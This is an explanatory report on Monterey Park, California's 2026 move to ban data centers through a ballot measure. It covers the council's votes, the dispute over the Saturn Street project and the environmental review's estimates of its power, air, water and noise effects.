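# Monterey Park's Ballot Measure to Ban Data Centers

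## What did Monterey Park's city council decide on February 4, 2026?

Monterey Park is a city of roughly 60,000 people in the San Gabriel Valley, east of Los Angeles. On February 4, 2026, its city council voted unanimously to have staff prepare a ballot measure that would ban data centers throughout the city. A data center is a building that houses many networked computers for storing and processing data, with its own power and cooling equipment. A developer had applied to build one in Saturn Park, a largely vacant business park next to a residential neighborhood, and on the afternoon of the vote the developer's lawyer had threatened to sue.

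On February 4, 2026, the council gave staff a month to come back with proposals, but did not ban data centers. De Anda (2026), in *Voters could decide fate of proposed Monterey Park data center*, reported for the television station KABC that the decision could lead to a public vote, and that a temporary halt on data center applications stayed in force in the meantime. This eventually led to Measure NDC, a citywide ban that went before the voters on June 2.

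### The council, the developer and the opposition

The five council members were Elizabeth Yang, the mayor; Henry Lo, the mayor pro tem (deputy mayor); Vinh Ngo, whose District 5 includes the site; Jose Sanchez; and Thomas Wong. Karl Berger, the city attorney, advised them on the law, and Inez Alvarez, the city manager, ran the staff. At the previous meeting, on January 21, Yang and Sanchez had spoken in favor of considering a permanent ban, according to LAist's *How Monterey Park residents pushed back on a data center*.

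The developer was HMC StratCap, part of the Australian asset manager HMC Capital. Bisnow's *Monterey Park Votes To Explore A Permanent Data Center Ban* reported that HMC Capital paid $39 million in December 2024 for the property at 1977 Saturn Street, an office building with a parking lot. But Global Energy Monitor's *1977 Saturn Data Center Project power station* lists a different parent, DigiCo Infrastructure REIT. The developer's main representatives were James Pugh of the law firm Sheppard Mullin, who handled legal matters; Laziza Lambert, the project's spokesperson; and Fabian Nunez, a former legislator who worked with Lambert at Actum, a public affairs firm that had joined the project in early January.

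Two groups led the opposition. No Data Center Monterey Park brought together residents and activists, who held teach-ins, canvassed and handed out yard signs. SGV Progressive Action, a San Gabriel Valley activist organization, spread news of the project on social media in December 2025. Steven Kung, who lives about 1,300 feet from the site and became one of the organizers, learned about the project from those posts.

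The most visible supporters were the building trades: electricians, plumbers, sprinkler fitters, ironworkers, carpenters and sheet metal workers. Local 11 of the electricians' union, which has about 12,000 members in the Los Angeles area, sent several speakers. David Hanson of the United Association, the plumbing trades' union, said his union had already signed a workforce agreement with local hiring requirements for the project.

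### Power, land and environmental review

The developer planned a building of about 247,000 square feet with a peak demand of nearly 50 megawatts. Streetsblog LA's *Monterey Park to Draft Ballot Measure Banning Data Centers* (2026) gave the demand as nearly 50 megawatts "a day", but a megawatt is already a rate of electricity use. Daily use is measured in megawatt-hours, and a building that drew 50 megawatts around the clock would use 1,200 megawatt-hours in a day.

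A California city's general plan sets its overall policy for land use. Its zoning rules, which specify what owners may build on each piece of land, must agree with that plan. Monterey Park voters approved the land-use part of their city's general plan in 2020 as Measure JJ, which authorized the council to write the matching zoning. In late 2024, the council used that power to allow data centers in Saturn Park if the developer first obtained a development agreement, a contract with the city, adopted by ordinance, that sets a project's terms. The council was free to refuse such an agreement.

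On January 21, the council had adopted a 45-day moratorium on data centers at Ngo's request (City of Monterey Park, 2026). A moratorium is a temporary halt on accepting or processing applications for a kind of development.

Much of the argument on February 4 concerned the California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA), a state law that requires public bodies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it. A city can issue a mitigated negative declaration (MND) if it finds that a project, with agreed changes, will have no significant effect. If the project may have significant effects, the city must prepare an environmental impact report (EIR), which is longer and more demanding. The City of Monterey Park's *1977 Saturn Data Center Project Public Review Draft Initial Study* (2024) was a draft MND produced with the consulting firm Kimley-Horn. Residents wanted an EIR, and the developer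 agreed to one in December 2025.

### The meeting

Pugh emailed his letter to the council at 3:34 p.m., about three hours before the meeting. He accused the city of bias and of violating his client's constitutional rights, and asked it not to ban data centers in any manner. Berger rejected the accusations the same afternoon in the City of Monterey Park's *Response to Your February 4, 2026 Letter Regarding Agenda Item 9.A* (2026), adding that the developer had promised to inform residents about the project and then "did nothing".

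By evening the chamber was full, and latecomers watched on a screen in the lobby. Yang had close to 80 speaker cards. She asked people not to repeat each other, because about 20 people had left the January meeting without getting a turn to speak. The fullest record of what followed is on City Council Transcripts, a website with machine-made transcripts of council meetings. The transcripts garble some names and passages but preserve the order of events and the motions.

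Ngo had proposed the item, number 9.A on the agenda. Yang read it out, saying the council would consider whether "to direct the city manager and city attorney to prepare a ballot proposition" that would prohibit data centers citywide and allow housing development in Saturn Park. She also warned that the council could not discuss the application for 1977 Saturn Street because it was not on the agenda. The distinction mattered for Wong, who asked whether he could take part. Berger answered that the state's political ethics commission had advised Wong to stay out of decisions on 1977 Saturn Street, but that a general policy on data centers was a different matter.

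In his introduction, Ngo said the sentiment he was hearing in the city was against a data center. He said Saturn Park had stood mostly empty for seven or eight years and needed a better use (he put the vacancy rate at 86 percent; Wong later said 70 to 80 percent). He wanted staff to look into a ballot proposition so that all residents would have a voice.

About 75 people then spoke on the item, and roughly a third of them favored the project or opposed a ban. De Anda reported that nearly 80 people were there to voice opposition, but that seems to be the number of speaker cards from both sides combined.

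The residents who opposed the project talked about diesel exhaust, noise, water, electricity bills and home values. Many were just as angry about how late they had heard of it. One man said he lived 50 to 100 feet from the corner of the planned building, worked from home and had a month-old child. Another resident's daughters brought an owl pellet and explained that the owls in their canyon hunt by ear.

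The trades speakers answered that backup generators run only for tests and outages, that the cooling system would recirculate its water, and that the work would support local families. Mark Rudholm, a resident who had worked in data centers, called them "quiet, secure, low-impact neighbors". Residents booed, and union members who lived in the city objected to being treated as outsiders. Several residents, some of them union members too, replied that they did not oppose union labor and would welcome it back to build something else.

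Pugh repeated at the podium that the city was creating "real litigation risk and financial liability". Berger said he had already told Pugh that such claims were "misinformed and misleading".

After the last residents spoke, Alvarez said that staff would look into possible ballot language and bring options back in March, but that the council was not placing anything on a ballot. Sanchez said that he saw a ban as the only path forward and that a measure from the community would probably be more permanent. Lo spoke mostly about the lack of state rules and urged support for SB 978, a state bill that would ban backup diesel generators at data centers and keep data centers from passing electricity costs on to other customers. Yang, who spoke last, asked staff to collect residents' views on the ballot wording.

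Just before the vote, Yang described the task as preparing a ballot proposition, and Ngo corrected her, saying that staff were to "explore options". Berger agreed that this was what he was hearing. Wong moved "to adopt staff recommendation with the direction that we've provided to staff", Sanchez seconded, and all five voted yes. The meeting had run just past midnight, so the vote took place on February 5.

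This explains why accounts of the vote differ. Streetsblog LA wrote that the council had approved a motion to draft ballot language, which matches the agenda item. The City of Monterey Park's *Monterey Park City Council Directs Staff to Explore Options* (2026) used the looser wording from the end of the debate, and listed both a possible ballot measure and zoning rules that the council could adopt by itself. The looser wording formally kept the council's choices open, but it made little practical difference because Berger had promised the council something to consider by March 4. At an April meeting transcribed by City Council Transcripts (2026), city staff said the council's direction had shifted on February 4 from zoning alone to zoning plus a ballot proposition, because a ban approved by voters would offer stronger long-term protection.

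### Why both sides disliked a ballot measure

People who wanted a ban argued against putting it to a city vote, mainly because they worried that the developer's money would influence the result. Carrie, a District 5 resident and a lawyer, said that a ballot measure was a political campaign and therefore "subject to being deeply influenced by the deep pockets of the applicant". She pointed out that most voters live some distance from Saturn Park, that many do not speak English as a first language, and that few would read the project's documents. The developer was already sending out flyers and running Facebook ads. Emily Chu, of No Data Center Monterey Park, asked what the council would do to counter that campaign between February and a November election.

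Some residents also felt that the council was backing away. Two weeks earlier, it had told staff to draft a ban that the council could pass itself, and residents complained that it now wanted them to do the work. A vote would also leave out people with a stake in the outcome, such as green card holders and neighbors across the city line in Montebello.

Carrie and others proposed two alternatives. The council could repeal Ordinance 2253, the 2024 ordinance that had allowed data centers in Saturn Park, or residents could gather signatures from 10 percent of registered voters for their own initiative, which the council could then adopt without an election. Berger advised against the repeal. He said the older code allowed "data processing facilities", so the city would end up arguing with applicants over whether a data center was one. Residents were free to start a petition that night.

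Some opponents of the project did want a vote. A District 3 resident, who had suggested one in January, thought money would have limited influence in a town where people know their neighbors. "They have the money, but we have the people," he said. Others called a vote risky but said they were ready to knock on doors.

The unions, by contrast, objected that any ban was premature while the developer was offering the EIR that residents had asked for. Jorge Hernandez of Local 11 told the council that "if the EIR shows problems, that's that", but that the council should not say no before it had the facts. Godfrey Washira of CREED LA, another group that supported the EIR, said the group had doubted the project at first but changed its mind after studying it. Kung said that CREED LA had earlier filed some 40 pages of criticism, and he accused the developer of buying the group's support.

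The unions had a point, because HMC StratCap's was the only data center application in the city, and a general ban would in practice decide it before anyone had finished the fuller study. But while an EIR would have estimated the noise and emissions from one building on Saturn Street, it could not have determined whether residents wanted data centers in their city at all. Many of the speakers said that no study would change their minds.

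Some residents suspected that the ballot measure was meant to help the developer. Nunez denied this, saying that his side did not want an election either and that the initiative was not theirs. The developer's later conduct fits his denial. LAist reported that HMC StratCap executive Bryan Marsh told the council in March that forcing a June election "severely degrades our ability to work together".

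Ngo took the complaints from both sides as a sign that he had found the right place for further discussion. The residents' fear of a long, expensive campaign depended partly on the election date. Most speakers who mentioned a date assumed November, but Wong raised the possibility of June during the debate, and the council chose it. This helped the residents by leaving three months for campaigning once the measure was on the ballot.

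### The proposal to add housing

Item 9.A paired the ban with permission for housing in Saturn Park. The two were connected because, if the city ruled out the one business that wanted to build there, something else would have to fill the site. Wong was mainly concerned about the vacancy. He said that demand for offices had not come back and that, apart from data centers, probably little except fairly dense housing would make financial sense.

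The District 3 resident who favored a vote told the council that state housing targets required the city to plan for about 5,200 homes between 2021 and 2029, up from about 770 in the previous period. He argued that if the city did not find room in places like Saturn Park, the state would push apartment buildings into streets of single-family houses. Sanchez confirmed that the target was over 5,000.

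Berger explained why housing might need to go to the voters. The council had recently changed the zoning to allow some mixed housing in Saturn Park. If it went much further without voter approval, someone could challenge the new rules as inconsistent with the land-use plan that voters approved in 2020.

Residents mostly wanted the two questions kept separate, including many who liked the idea of housing. The City of Monterey Park (2026) published nearly identical letters from more than a dozen people, evidently written from a shared template, asking the council to remove the housing component and deal with it in "a separate, community-driven public process". Dave Jones, a resident of more than 45 years, said at the podium that a combined measure would confuse the issue and not produce a true vote.

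The objection was sound because a combined measure would have forced residents who opposed both data centers and apartment buildings to accept the housing in order to get the ban. A campaign against density could also have defeated the ban. Wong and Sanchez both left open the possibility of separate measures. The City of Monterey Park's *Monterey Park City Council Places Data Center Prohibition on June 2 Ballot* (2026) described the measure that the council settled on in March as a ban on data centers, with no housing provision.

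### Timeline

- January 2024: HMC StratCap proposes the data center, by the account of its opponents' petition, Action Network's *No Data Centers in Monterey Park!*
- October 2024: The city publishes its draft MND.
- November 2024: The council adopts Ordinance 2253, which allows data centers in Saturn Park.
- December 2024: HMC Capital buys 1977 Saturn Street.
- November 14, 2025: The developer asks the city to postpone the council's November 19 hearing on the project.
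- December 3, 2025: The developer asks for another postponement.
- December 20, 2025: The developer agrees to an EIR.
- January 21, 2026: The council adopts a 45-day moratorium on data centers.
- February 4, 2026: The council directs staff to work on a ballot measure.
- March 4, 2026: The council places the ban on the June ballot and extends the moratorium.
- May 6, 2026: The council passes its own citywide ban, Ordinance 2278, according to City Council Transcripts' *Monterey Park, California* (2026).
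- June 2, 2026: Residents vote on Measure NDC, a ban that only another citywide vote could reverse, as the radio station KSFO reported that day.

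## What would the data center have been, and how large were its expected effects?

Most of the numbers in the dispute came from the City of Monterey Park's *Public Review Draft Initial Study/Mitigated Negative Declaration* (MND) of October 2024. City planners and their consultants at Kimley-Horn concluded that the project needed mitigation for archaeology, tribal cultural resources, soils and hazardous materials. They found no significant effect in the areas residents talked about most, which were air, energy, greenhouse gases, water and noise, and proposed no mitigation for them.

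The water estimates are fairly reliable, and several widely repeated claims about water were wrong. The analysis is weakest on the diesel generators, because the consultants left generator exhaust out of the pollution totals.

### The design in 2024

The site covers 15.8 acres, about 7.5 miles east of downtown Los Angeles. It has a two-story office building from 1979, 847 parking spaces, and one diesel backup generator. A bank used the building as offices and a data center until 2016, and it has been vacant since.

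HMC StratCap planned to demolish the existing building and put up a one-story building of 218,400 square feet. It would be 36 feet high, or 46.5 feet to the top of the screens around the rooftop equipment. About half of the floor space would be for data halls, the rooms that hold the servers. Construction would take two years. The developer would remove about 186 of the site's 337 trees and plant 77.

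The building would draw up to 49.9 MW from the local utility, Southern California Edison, through a new substation on the site. The plans set aside 36 MW for the computers and nearly all the rest for cooling, since servers turn electricity into heat. On the roof, 23 air-cooled chillers connected to a closed loop would remove the heat without evaporating water.

If the grid failed, batteries would power the computers until the diesel generators started. The 2024 plans included 14 generators of 4 MW each, 12 to run the building and two as spares. Twelve would produce 48 MW, slightly less than the 49.9 MW the consultants said they would cover. Each generator would sit on a 7,000-gallon tank with enough fuel for about a day, so the site could hold 98,000 gallons of diesel.

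The generators, with exhaust stacks up to 40 feet high, would stand outdoors in a row on the north side of the building, behind a 20-foot wall. La Loma Park, a plant nursery and the city's water tanks are to the north, with more houses beyond them. The nearest homes are 65 feet from the edge of the site on the west and 165 feet on the northeast.

### The larger version of 2025

By the fall of 2025 the project had grown by 13 percent. The City of Monterey Park (2025) gave its size as 247,480 square feet in the notice for the November 19 hearing, but still relied on the 2024 study for the environmental findings. Streetsblog LA reported 24 generators, and Global Energy Monitor lists 96 MW of diesel capacity at the site, which matches 24 units of 4 MW each.

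| | October 2024 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Building | 218,400 square feet | 247,480 square feet |
| Peak demand | 49.9 MW | nearly 50 MW |
| Diesel generators | 14 | 24 |
| Combined generator capacity | 56 MW | 96 MW |

In its notice, the city gave no reason for the change. The extra generators are odd because peak demand stayed about the same. The first design needed 12 generators to run the building and had two spares. Twenty-four is exactly twice 12, so the developer may have wanted a full duplicate set instead, though this is only a guess. Some data center customers pay for this kind of redundancy, and it would not mean that all 24 would run at once.

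The 2024 estimates for noise, fuel and greenhouse gases are based on a project with 14 generators, so residents who read the study in late 2025 saw figures for a smaller data center than the one on the agenda.

### Did the generators need a state license?

The California Energy Commission licenses thermal power plants with a capacity of 50 MW or more, and it has applied this rule to the backup generators of large data centers. DFWCGI (2024), the engineering firm that calculated the load for the developer, put the Saturn Street project's peak at 49,999 kilowatts, one kilowatt below the threshold. The firm called this a conservative estimate made early in the design, but a total so close to the threshold was probably deliberate.

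The generators could produce more than 50 MW in both versions of the project, so whether they needed a license depends on whether one counts their capacity or the building's demand. For data centers, the commission has generally counted the building's demand, because backup generators that cannot send power to the grid never produce more than the building uses. By that method, the project was exempt.

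The city evidently agreed, since its list of required approvals included permits from the regional air regulator and for Edison's power lines, but no license from the Energy Commission. Without that license requirement, the city was the main decision-maker on the project. The project also had little room to grow, since any real increase in the building's demand would have pushed it over 50 MW.

### How much electricity would it have used?

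The consultants estimated yearly electricity use by assuming that the building would run at its peak every hour of the year. Multiplying 49,999 kilowatts by 8,760 hours gives 438 million kilowatt-hours (kWh). *A Data Center That Uses More Power Than the Whole City*, an opinion piece published before the hearing planned for December 2025, cited a figure about 1 percent lower, 434 million kWh, from the project's papers. Its author, Je-Show Yang, is a community health advocate, not the mayor, Elizabeth Yang.

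Both are upper limits. The consultants noted that daily use would vary with how many servers the clients installed and how hard they ran them. Cooling would vary too. Engineers measure a data center's overhead by its power usage effectiveness, which is the total power divided by the power used by the computing equipment. The lowest possible value is 1. The engineers' peak estimate had 33,000 kilowatts for servers and 16,833 for mechanical equipment, which gives a ratio of total to computing power of about 1.5. But the consultants expected an average of 1.2, because the chillers could use cool outside air for much of the year. If the servers drew 33,000 kilowatts all year at a ratio of 1.2, the building would use about 347 million kWh, a fifth less than the official figure.

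The consultants called the demand negligible because it came to 0.64 percent of all the electricity used in Los Angeles County, but almost any single building would use a small share of the county's electricity. They also cited a forecast that demand in Edison's service area, which covers much of Southern California, would grow by about 8,000 million kWh between 2024 and 2030. The data center alone would account for more than 5 percent of that growth.

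Opponents used comparisons that made the project look large, and these need some checking.

Shaolei Ren, an engineering professor at UC Riverside, estimated that the data center would use as much electricity as 40,000 homes, according to an L.A. Public Press article republished by People's Tribune. His estimate implies about 10,900 kWh per household a year, which is close to the national average. Californian households use much less, roughly 6,500 kWh, partly because of the mild climate and high prices. At full load, the data center would therefore have used as much electricity as 67,000 California homes.

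Je-Show Yang put the data center's electricity use at "1.7 times the city's total residential use" without giving the underlying figure. The ratio implies that Monterey Park's homes use 255 million kWh a year, or roughly 12,800 kWh for each of about 20,000 households, which is nearly twice the Californian average. The 255 million kWh is more plausible as the consumption of the entire city, including shops, offices and public buildings, which would also fit the article's title.

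In their petition on Action Network, residents claimed the data center would mean "tripling the city's energy consumption." If the whole city uses about 255 million kWh, adding 434 million would bring the total to 689 million, or 2.7 times as much. Rounding that to three is fair for electricity, but the claim is not accurate for energy as a whole, which includes gasoline and natural gas.

The two claims about the city probably rest on the same number, and the word "residential" in the first is probably a mistake. If so, the mistake made the project look smaller, because the data center's maximum electricity use would be more than three times that of 20,000 average Californian households. The opponents were right on their basic point that one building on Saturn Street could have used more electricity than everything else in Monterey Park combined.

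### Air pollution and cancer risk

The South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in the Los Angeles region, publishes daily limits that cities use to decide whether a project's pollution is significant. For a building in operation, the limit is 55 pounds a day for nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog, and the same for fine particles. The consultants estimated that the data center would emit 0.25 pounds of nitrogen oxides and 0.13 pounds of fine particles a day.

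These numbers are so low because they do not include the generators. The consultants counted employees' cars (52 trips a day), landscaping equipment, paint and consumer products. They called a loss of grid power hypothetical and any estimate of it speculative, because Edison had confirmed that it could supply the site reliably. They left the pollution from routine generator tests to the air district, which would have to issue permits before the generators could run.

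Yet to estimate fuel use and greenhouse gases in other chapters, the consultants assumed that all 14 generators would each run for 50 hours a year and together burn about 199,000 gallons of diesel. They could have used the same assumption to estimate the exhaust, but their table of operating emissions has no line for it.

A 4 MW generator produces 4,000 kWh in an hour at full power, so it would reach the 55-pound daily limit in that hour if it emitted roughly 6.2 grams of nitrogen oxides per kWh. The federal standard for ordinary emergency engines of this size is 6.4 grams per kWh, for nitrogen oxides and hydrocarbons together. The standard for the cleanest class of large generator engines is 0.67 grams. At full power, one ordinary generator could therefore reach the daily limit in about an hour, while one of the cleanest could run for about nine hours.

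Routine tests would usually stay well below the limit. According to the noise chapter, staff would test the generators one at a time, each for 15 to 30 minutes a month, or three to six hours a year. But in a blackout, twelve generators at full power would exceed the limit within an hour, even with the cleanest engines.

Je-Show Yang argued that residents could not tell how often the generators would run. According to the article, federal rules allow 50 hours a year for testing, and the air district's permits allow up to 200 hours of emergency operation as well as routine maintenance. At 50 hours each, the 24 generators in the later design would run for a combined 1,200 hours a year, compared with 700 for the original 14.

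The cancer estimate also covers only construction. The consultants calculated that diesel exhaust from two years of construction would add a risk of 2.49 cases per million people for the nearest residents and 0.11 for nearby workers. The air district treats an added risk of 10 per million as significant. The consultants gave no number for the decades of operation and referred again to the air district's permits, which would require a separate health analysis.

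The estimate also left out pollution from power plants. The table of operating emissions lists zero for energy in every column, because the software counts only natural gas burned on the site and the data center would burn none. Some of the 438 million kWh would still come from gas-fired plants elsewhere in the region. Such studies normally leave this pollution out, and it would not fall on Saturn Park in particular, but the data center would add to it.

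The table of pollution at the nearest homes also shows signs of haste. It lists 7.54 pounds of nitrogen oxides, which is the figure for organic gases in an earlier table, instead of the correct 0.09. The mistake does not affect the conclusion, since both numbers are far below the limit.

In KABC's *Monterey Park neighbors push back on proposed data center* (Granda, 2026), Meredith Stevenson of the Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, said the generators emit particles and nitrogen oxides that cause asthma, lung cancer and heart problems. StratCap replied that its generators were among the most environmentally advanced available for emergency use, that hospitals rely on the same kind, and that the air district regulates and monitors them.

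The air district probably would have kept the routine tests within its limits, and clean engines would have made this fairly easy. But the city was preparing to find that the project would have no significant effect on air quality, even though it had no estimate for the project's largest source of local air pollution. That alone gave residents good reason to ask for an EIR.

### Greenhouse gases

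The consultants estimated that the data center would emit 85,309 metric tons of carbon dioxide equivalent in its first year, or about 1.4 tons for every resident of Monterey Park. Electricity accounted for 83,020 tons, or about 97 percent. The generators added 2,062 tons, assuming each ran for 50 hours, and other sources made up the remaining 227 tons.

The city judged the project by whether it was consistent with existing climate plans, and no numerical limit applied. The main plan was the city's own from 2012, which sets citywide goals but no limits for individual projects. The consultants checked the project against the plan's measures, such as efficient buildings, water conservation and recycling, and found it consistent with those that applied. The building could more than double the city's electricity use, and it passed partly because the plan was not written with such a building in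 mind.

The estimate of emissions from electricity may also be low. The consultants reported that Edison's power produced 552 pounds of carbon dioxide equivalent per megawatt-hour in 2022. At that rate, 437,991 megawatt-hours would produce about 110,000 metric tons, a third more than their figure. Their figure implies a rate of about 418 pounds, which may have been allowing for a cleaner grid by 2027, when the data center would open.

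The consultants' longer-term projections assumed a cleaner grid, since California law sets a goal of fully clean electricity by 2045. They projected that the project's emissions would fall to 64,883 tons in 2035 and 2,204 tons in 2045, when almost all of them would come from the diesel generators. This is a reasonable way to forecast, but the decline would come from the grid rather than the building's design, and it depends on the state and Edison meeting their targets while demand from data centers and other users grows.

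### Water

Water was a common worry at the meetings, and it is where the public claims departed furthest from the study.

Granda reported that the facility could use more than 15,000 gallons a day to cool its servers. That is close to the consultants' estimate of 15,734 gallons of wastewater a day for the whole site, including toilets and sinks. World Ecology (2026) described residents' concerns about 12 million gallons a year for cooling. The consultants estimated about that much for all indoor and outdoor water use, or 33,031 gallons a day. The largest single item was landscaping, at 14,151 gallons a day.

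The cooling system would use almost no water once filled, because it would recirculate the same liquid. The consultants assumed the data halls would use 3,299 gallons of water a day, based on a standard rate for warehouses. The developer's engineers expected 207 gallons with ordinary fixtures.

The calculation did favor the project in one way, by counting water use for an existing building that had been empty since 2016. The consultants applied standard rates for offices and utility space, as though the building were in use, and subtracted the resulting 29,069 gallons a day from the project's expected use. That left a net increase of only 3,962 gallons a day. If landscaping was the only real use of water on the site, the increase would have been closer to 18,900 gallons a day.

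The data center's effect on the city's water supply would have been small. It would have used a total of 12 million gallons a year, or about 37 acre-feet, which is less than half of 1 percent of the more than 8,400 acre-feet the city expected to need in 2025.

The trades speakers who told the council that the cooling water would recirculate were right. The air-cooled chillers would have used little water, but such chillers generally need more electricity than systems that evaporate water, and their large fans make noise around the clock.

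### Noise

Monterey Park's code does not allow mechanical equipment to be louder than the existing background noise at neighboring properties, unless the background is very quiet, in which case a fixed limit applies. Acousticians measured the background noise at the edges of the site on January 31, 2024, and then modeled the noise from the chillers and generators. The results below are in decibels, weighted to match human hearing.

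| Nearest homes | Time | Background noise, which is the limit | Predicted noise from equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| West | Day | 56 | 50 |
| West | Night | 54 | 50 |
| Northeast | Day | 61 | 56 |
| Northeast | Night | 56 | 56 |

At night, the equipment would be exactly as loud as the background at the northeastern homes, according to the consultants' own figures. That complies with the code, with no margin, but it contradicts their conclusion that the equipment would be quieter than the background everywhere.

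Neighbors might hear a difference even if the data center complied with the code, because its noise would add to the existing noise. Decibels are logarithmic, so two sources of 56 decibels together make 59. The consultants described a 3-decibel increase in traffic noise as barely perceptible, but a steady mechanical sound at night may be easier to notice.

The acousticians cautiously assumed that all the chillers would run at full capacity day and night, although cool nights would require less. They also assumed a 16-foot sound-absorbing barrier on the roof, so the results depended on the developer building it as planned. The daytime figures included noise from testing the two generators closest to homes. The acousticians did not model a blackout with 12 generators running, because the city's code exempts emergency use.

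Je-Show Yang asked for decibel levels at nearby homes and for nighttime projections. The 2024 study included both, at least for the smaller design. The article also asked for a study of low-frequency hum, which was a better request because the hearing-weighted scale gives little weight to low frequencies. A building can meet a limit on that scale and still produce a hum that people notice indoors.

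The consultants predicted that construction noise would reach up to 67 decibels at the homes to the west, below the federal guideline of 80. They measured the distance from the middle of the site, 530 feet away, because they expected most of the work to take place there. Families living 65 feet from the boundary would have heard much more noise when crews worked near the edge. The city exempts construction during permitted hours from its noise limits, so the finding of no significant effect did not depend on the distance.

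### Was it an AI data center?

The plans suggest a more ordinary data center than opponents described. Opponents often called the project part of the AI boom, and the Action Network petition linked it to AI training. The petition also called it "hyperscale", a term for the very large data centers that companies such as Google and Amazon run for themselves.

Noemi Wyss's *Air Quality Analysis Memorandum* (2024), an appendix to the study, reproduces the architects' site plan, which shows seven data halls with a total of 3,584 cabinets, the tall racks that hold servers. Each cabinet would get about 10 kilowatts, and together they account for the 36 MW set aside for computers. In the main study, the consultants wrote that private clients would move their existing servers there or use the space to expand. In this arrangement, known as colocation, the landlord provides the space, power and cooling,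 and the tenants bring their own computers.

Ten kilowatts per cabinet is low for AI. A single server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, a standard AI machine from 2022, can use all of it. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 newer chips announced in 2024, draws about 120 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling. The 36 MW would supply about 300 of these racks, so a developer who wanted to fill the building with them would plan for far fewer than 3,584 cabinets.

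The data center's size also suggests that it would not have served the largest AI projects. Ren called the project "medium sized" in the article republished by People's Tribune, which cited an average of 45 MW for data centers already in operation. Companies train the most advanced AI models at sites that use hundreds of megawatts or more.

The building could still have been used for AI. Tenants could have run AI models for their customers on one or two servers per cabinet, or left some cabinets empty to give others more power. The developer could also have changed the layout and cooling before construction, and a building with 36 MW for computers would have been valuable to an AI company in 2026. The planned building grew by 29,000 square feet after the 2024 site plan, so that plan's cabinet count may not match the final design.

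The 2024 plans describe a general-purpose data center that could have hosted some AI. Hosting AI would have made little difference to the neighbors, because the chillers, the generators and the demand on the grid depend on how much power the computers use. Computers drawing 36 MW produce the same amount of heat whether they run email or AI.

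## How did the council go from allowing data centers to opposing them?

Between 2023 and 2025, the council added data centers to the city's zoning rules, though it never approved one. In January 2026, after about seven weeks of protest, it told staff to draft rules that would ban them. None of the five members cited a new study of the Saturn Street project as the reason. The biggest change over those weeks was that residents had learned about the project.

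### The rules, 2023 to 2025

The city first allowed data centers in 2023, when it adopted a plan for an area called the Marketplace. Timothy Hou, the city's community development director, told a council hearing that the plan expressly allowed them as a primary use, meaning the main business on a property (*MPK City Council Meeting, April 20, 2026*, 2026). Nobody applied to build one there.

Saturn Park took longer. Its older zoning rules allowed a "data processing facility", and a bank had run a data center at 1977 Saturn Street until 2016. In May 2024 the council set up an advisory commission, SPARC, to collect residents' views on new rules for the park. According to the City of Monterey Park's *Ordinance No. 2270* (2025), SPARC held four workshops in July and August, then voted 8–1 to recommend that the council allow more uses without removing any existing ones.

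The developer was already involved. In June 2024 the council had temporarily barred new land-use approvals in Saturn Park, and in July staff proposed extending the moratorium by ten and a half months. Citizen Portal's *City Council Considers Controversial Moratorium Extension for Saturn Park* (2024), an AI-generated summary that may contain errors, reports that Pugh asked the council to let the data center proceed and offered a development agreement with extra community benefits. Marsh, the StratCap executive, said a long delay could keep the company from closing its purchase of the property by August 30.

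Four months later, the council began requiring a development agreement for data centers. Zoneomics' *Monterey Park City Zoning Code* dates that rule, Ordinance 2253, to November 20, 2024. HMC Capital bought the property the next month. The new rule separated two kinds of building that the older code had not clearly distinguished. The definitions below are from the September 2025 version of the rules.

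| | Data processing facility | Data center |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Less than one acre | One acre or more |
| Main users | On the site | On and off the site |
| Who approves it | Staff, if it meets written standards | The council, through a development agreement |
| Environmental study | Not required | Required |

Hou said the city could handle a proposal for a data processing facility "ministerially", meaning that staff check it against written standards and must approve it if it meets them, so the council has no say. At 15.8 acres, the Saturn Street project was plainly a data center.

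The 2024 rule, usually described as the city's decision to allow data centers, named them as a permitted use in Saturn Park for the first time. It also gave the council a firm right to refuse them. Without the rule, the dispute over definitions that Berger later warned about could have made it much harder for the council to change its mind.

In January 2026, Wong denied that the council had written the rule for this developer, according to the machine-made transcript *City Council Meeting Jan 21 2026* (2026). He said the rezoning was not connected to any specific data center and had added possible uses, including housing. The council knew about the project, since the developer had argued about the park's rules that summer and the city published its environmental study three weeks before the vote. That does not make the rule a favor to the developer, because a city with one large application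 in hand has an obvious reason to decide how it will handle such applications.

On September 17, 2025, the council passed Ordinance 2270, which added breweries, housing mixed with businesses, and other uses to those allowed in Saturn Park and kept the existing terms for data centers. All five members voted yes, including Sanchez and Yang, who spoke for a ban four months later.

Dave Jones, the longtime resident who had opposed combining the ban with housing, told the council in April 2026 that all its members had "voted for a data center before it voted against a data center". That fairly describes the zoning votes, but the members had not voted on the building itself.

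The members had practical reasons to keep data centers on the list. Lo said in January that the empty office building was producing no jobs or economic activity. He also said that state policy had pushed cities to consider revenue in land-use decisions. The developer was promising more than $5 million a year in taxes. Lo recalled that some people at the SPARC meetings did not want housing in Saturn Park.

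### From the application to the December hearing

Opponents say the developer first proposed the project in January 2024. On October 31 of that year, the city issued a *Notice of Intent to Adopt a Mitigated Negative Declaration* (2024) and opened the draft study to public comment until December 2. A few organizations responded, including Advocates for the Environment. The developer submitted a revised design on October 27, 2025, according to the petition on Action Network.

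Three days later, the city published the *1977 Saturn Data Center City Council Public Hearing Notice* (2025), which set a hearing for November 19. Staff supported the MND. Their report for the hearing found that the project would have no significant environmental effects, as Pugh reminded the council in his February letter. Staff had also drafted an ordinance for a possible approval, stating that the city needed no further environmental review.

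Pugh asked for a postponement on November 14, about a day after the staff report was due, and the hearing moved from November 19 to December 3. The delay turned out badly for his client because several residents who later fought the project had not yet heard of it in mid-November. If the council had voted on November 19, it would probably have faced a much smaller crowd and had a staff recommendation to go ahead.

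On the morning of December 2, Pugh still seemed to expect a decision. He emailed the council a summary of facts about the project and asked members to read it before the hearing. The subject line was "Litigation Risk Letter", though he described the summary as simple answers to recent questions.

The next evening, people filled nearly every seat in the chamber and stood along the walls and in the hallways. People's Tribune's *Data Center Boom Coming to San Gabriel Valley* reported that more than 200 had emailed comments against the project. The council postponed its vote to January 21. Yang said the developer should take time to address the community's concerns, and Marsh promised public meetings to "set the record straight".

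A second reason for the delay was that the city had asked the state's political ethics commission whether Wong had a conflict of interest. He works for Southern California Edison, which would have sold the data center its electricity. Wong had stayed out of decisions on the project since it first reached the agenda in November.

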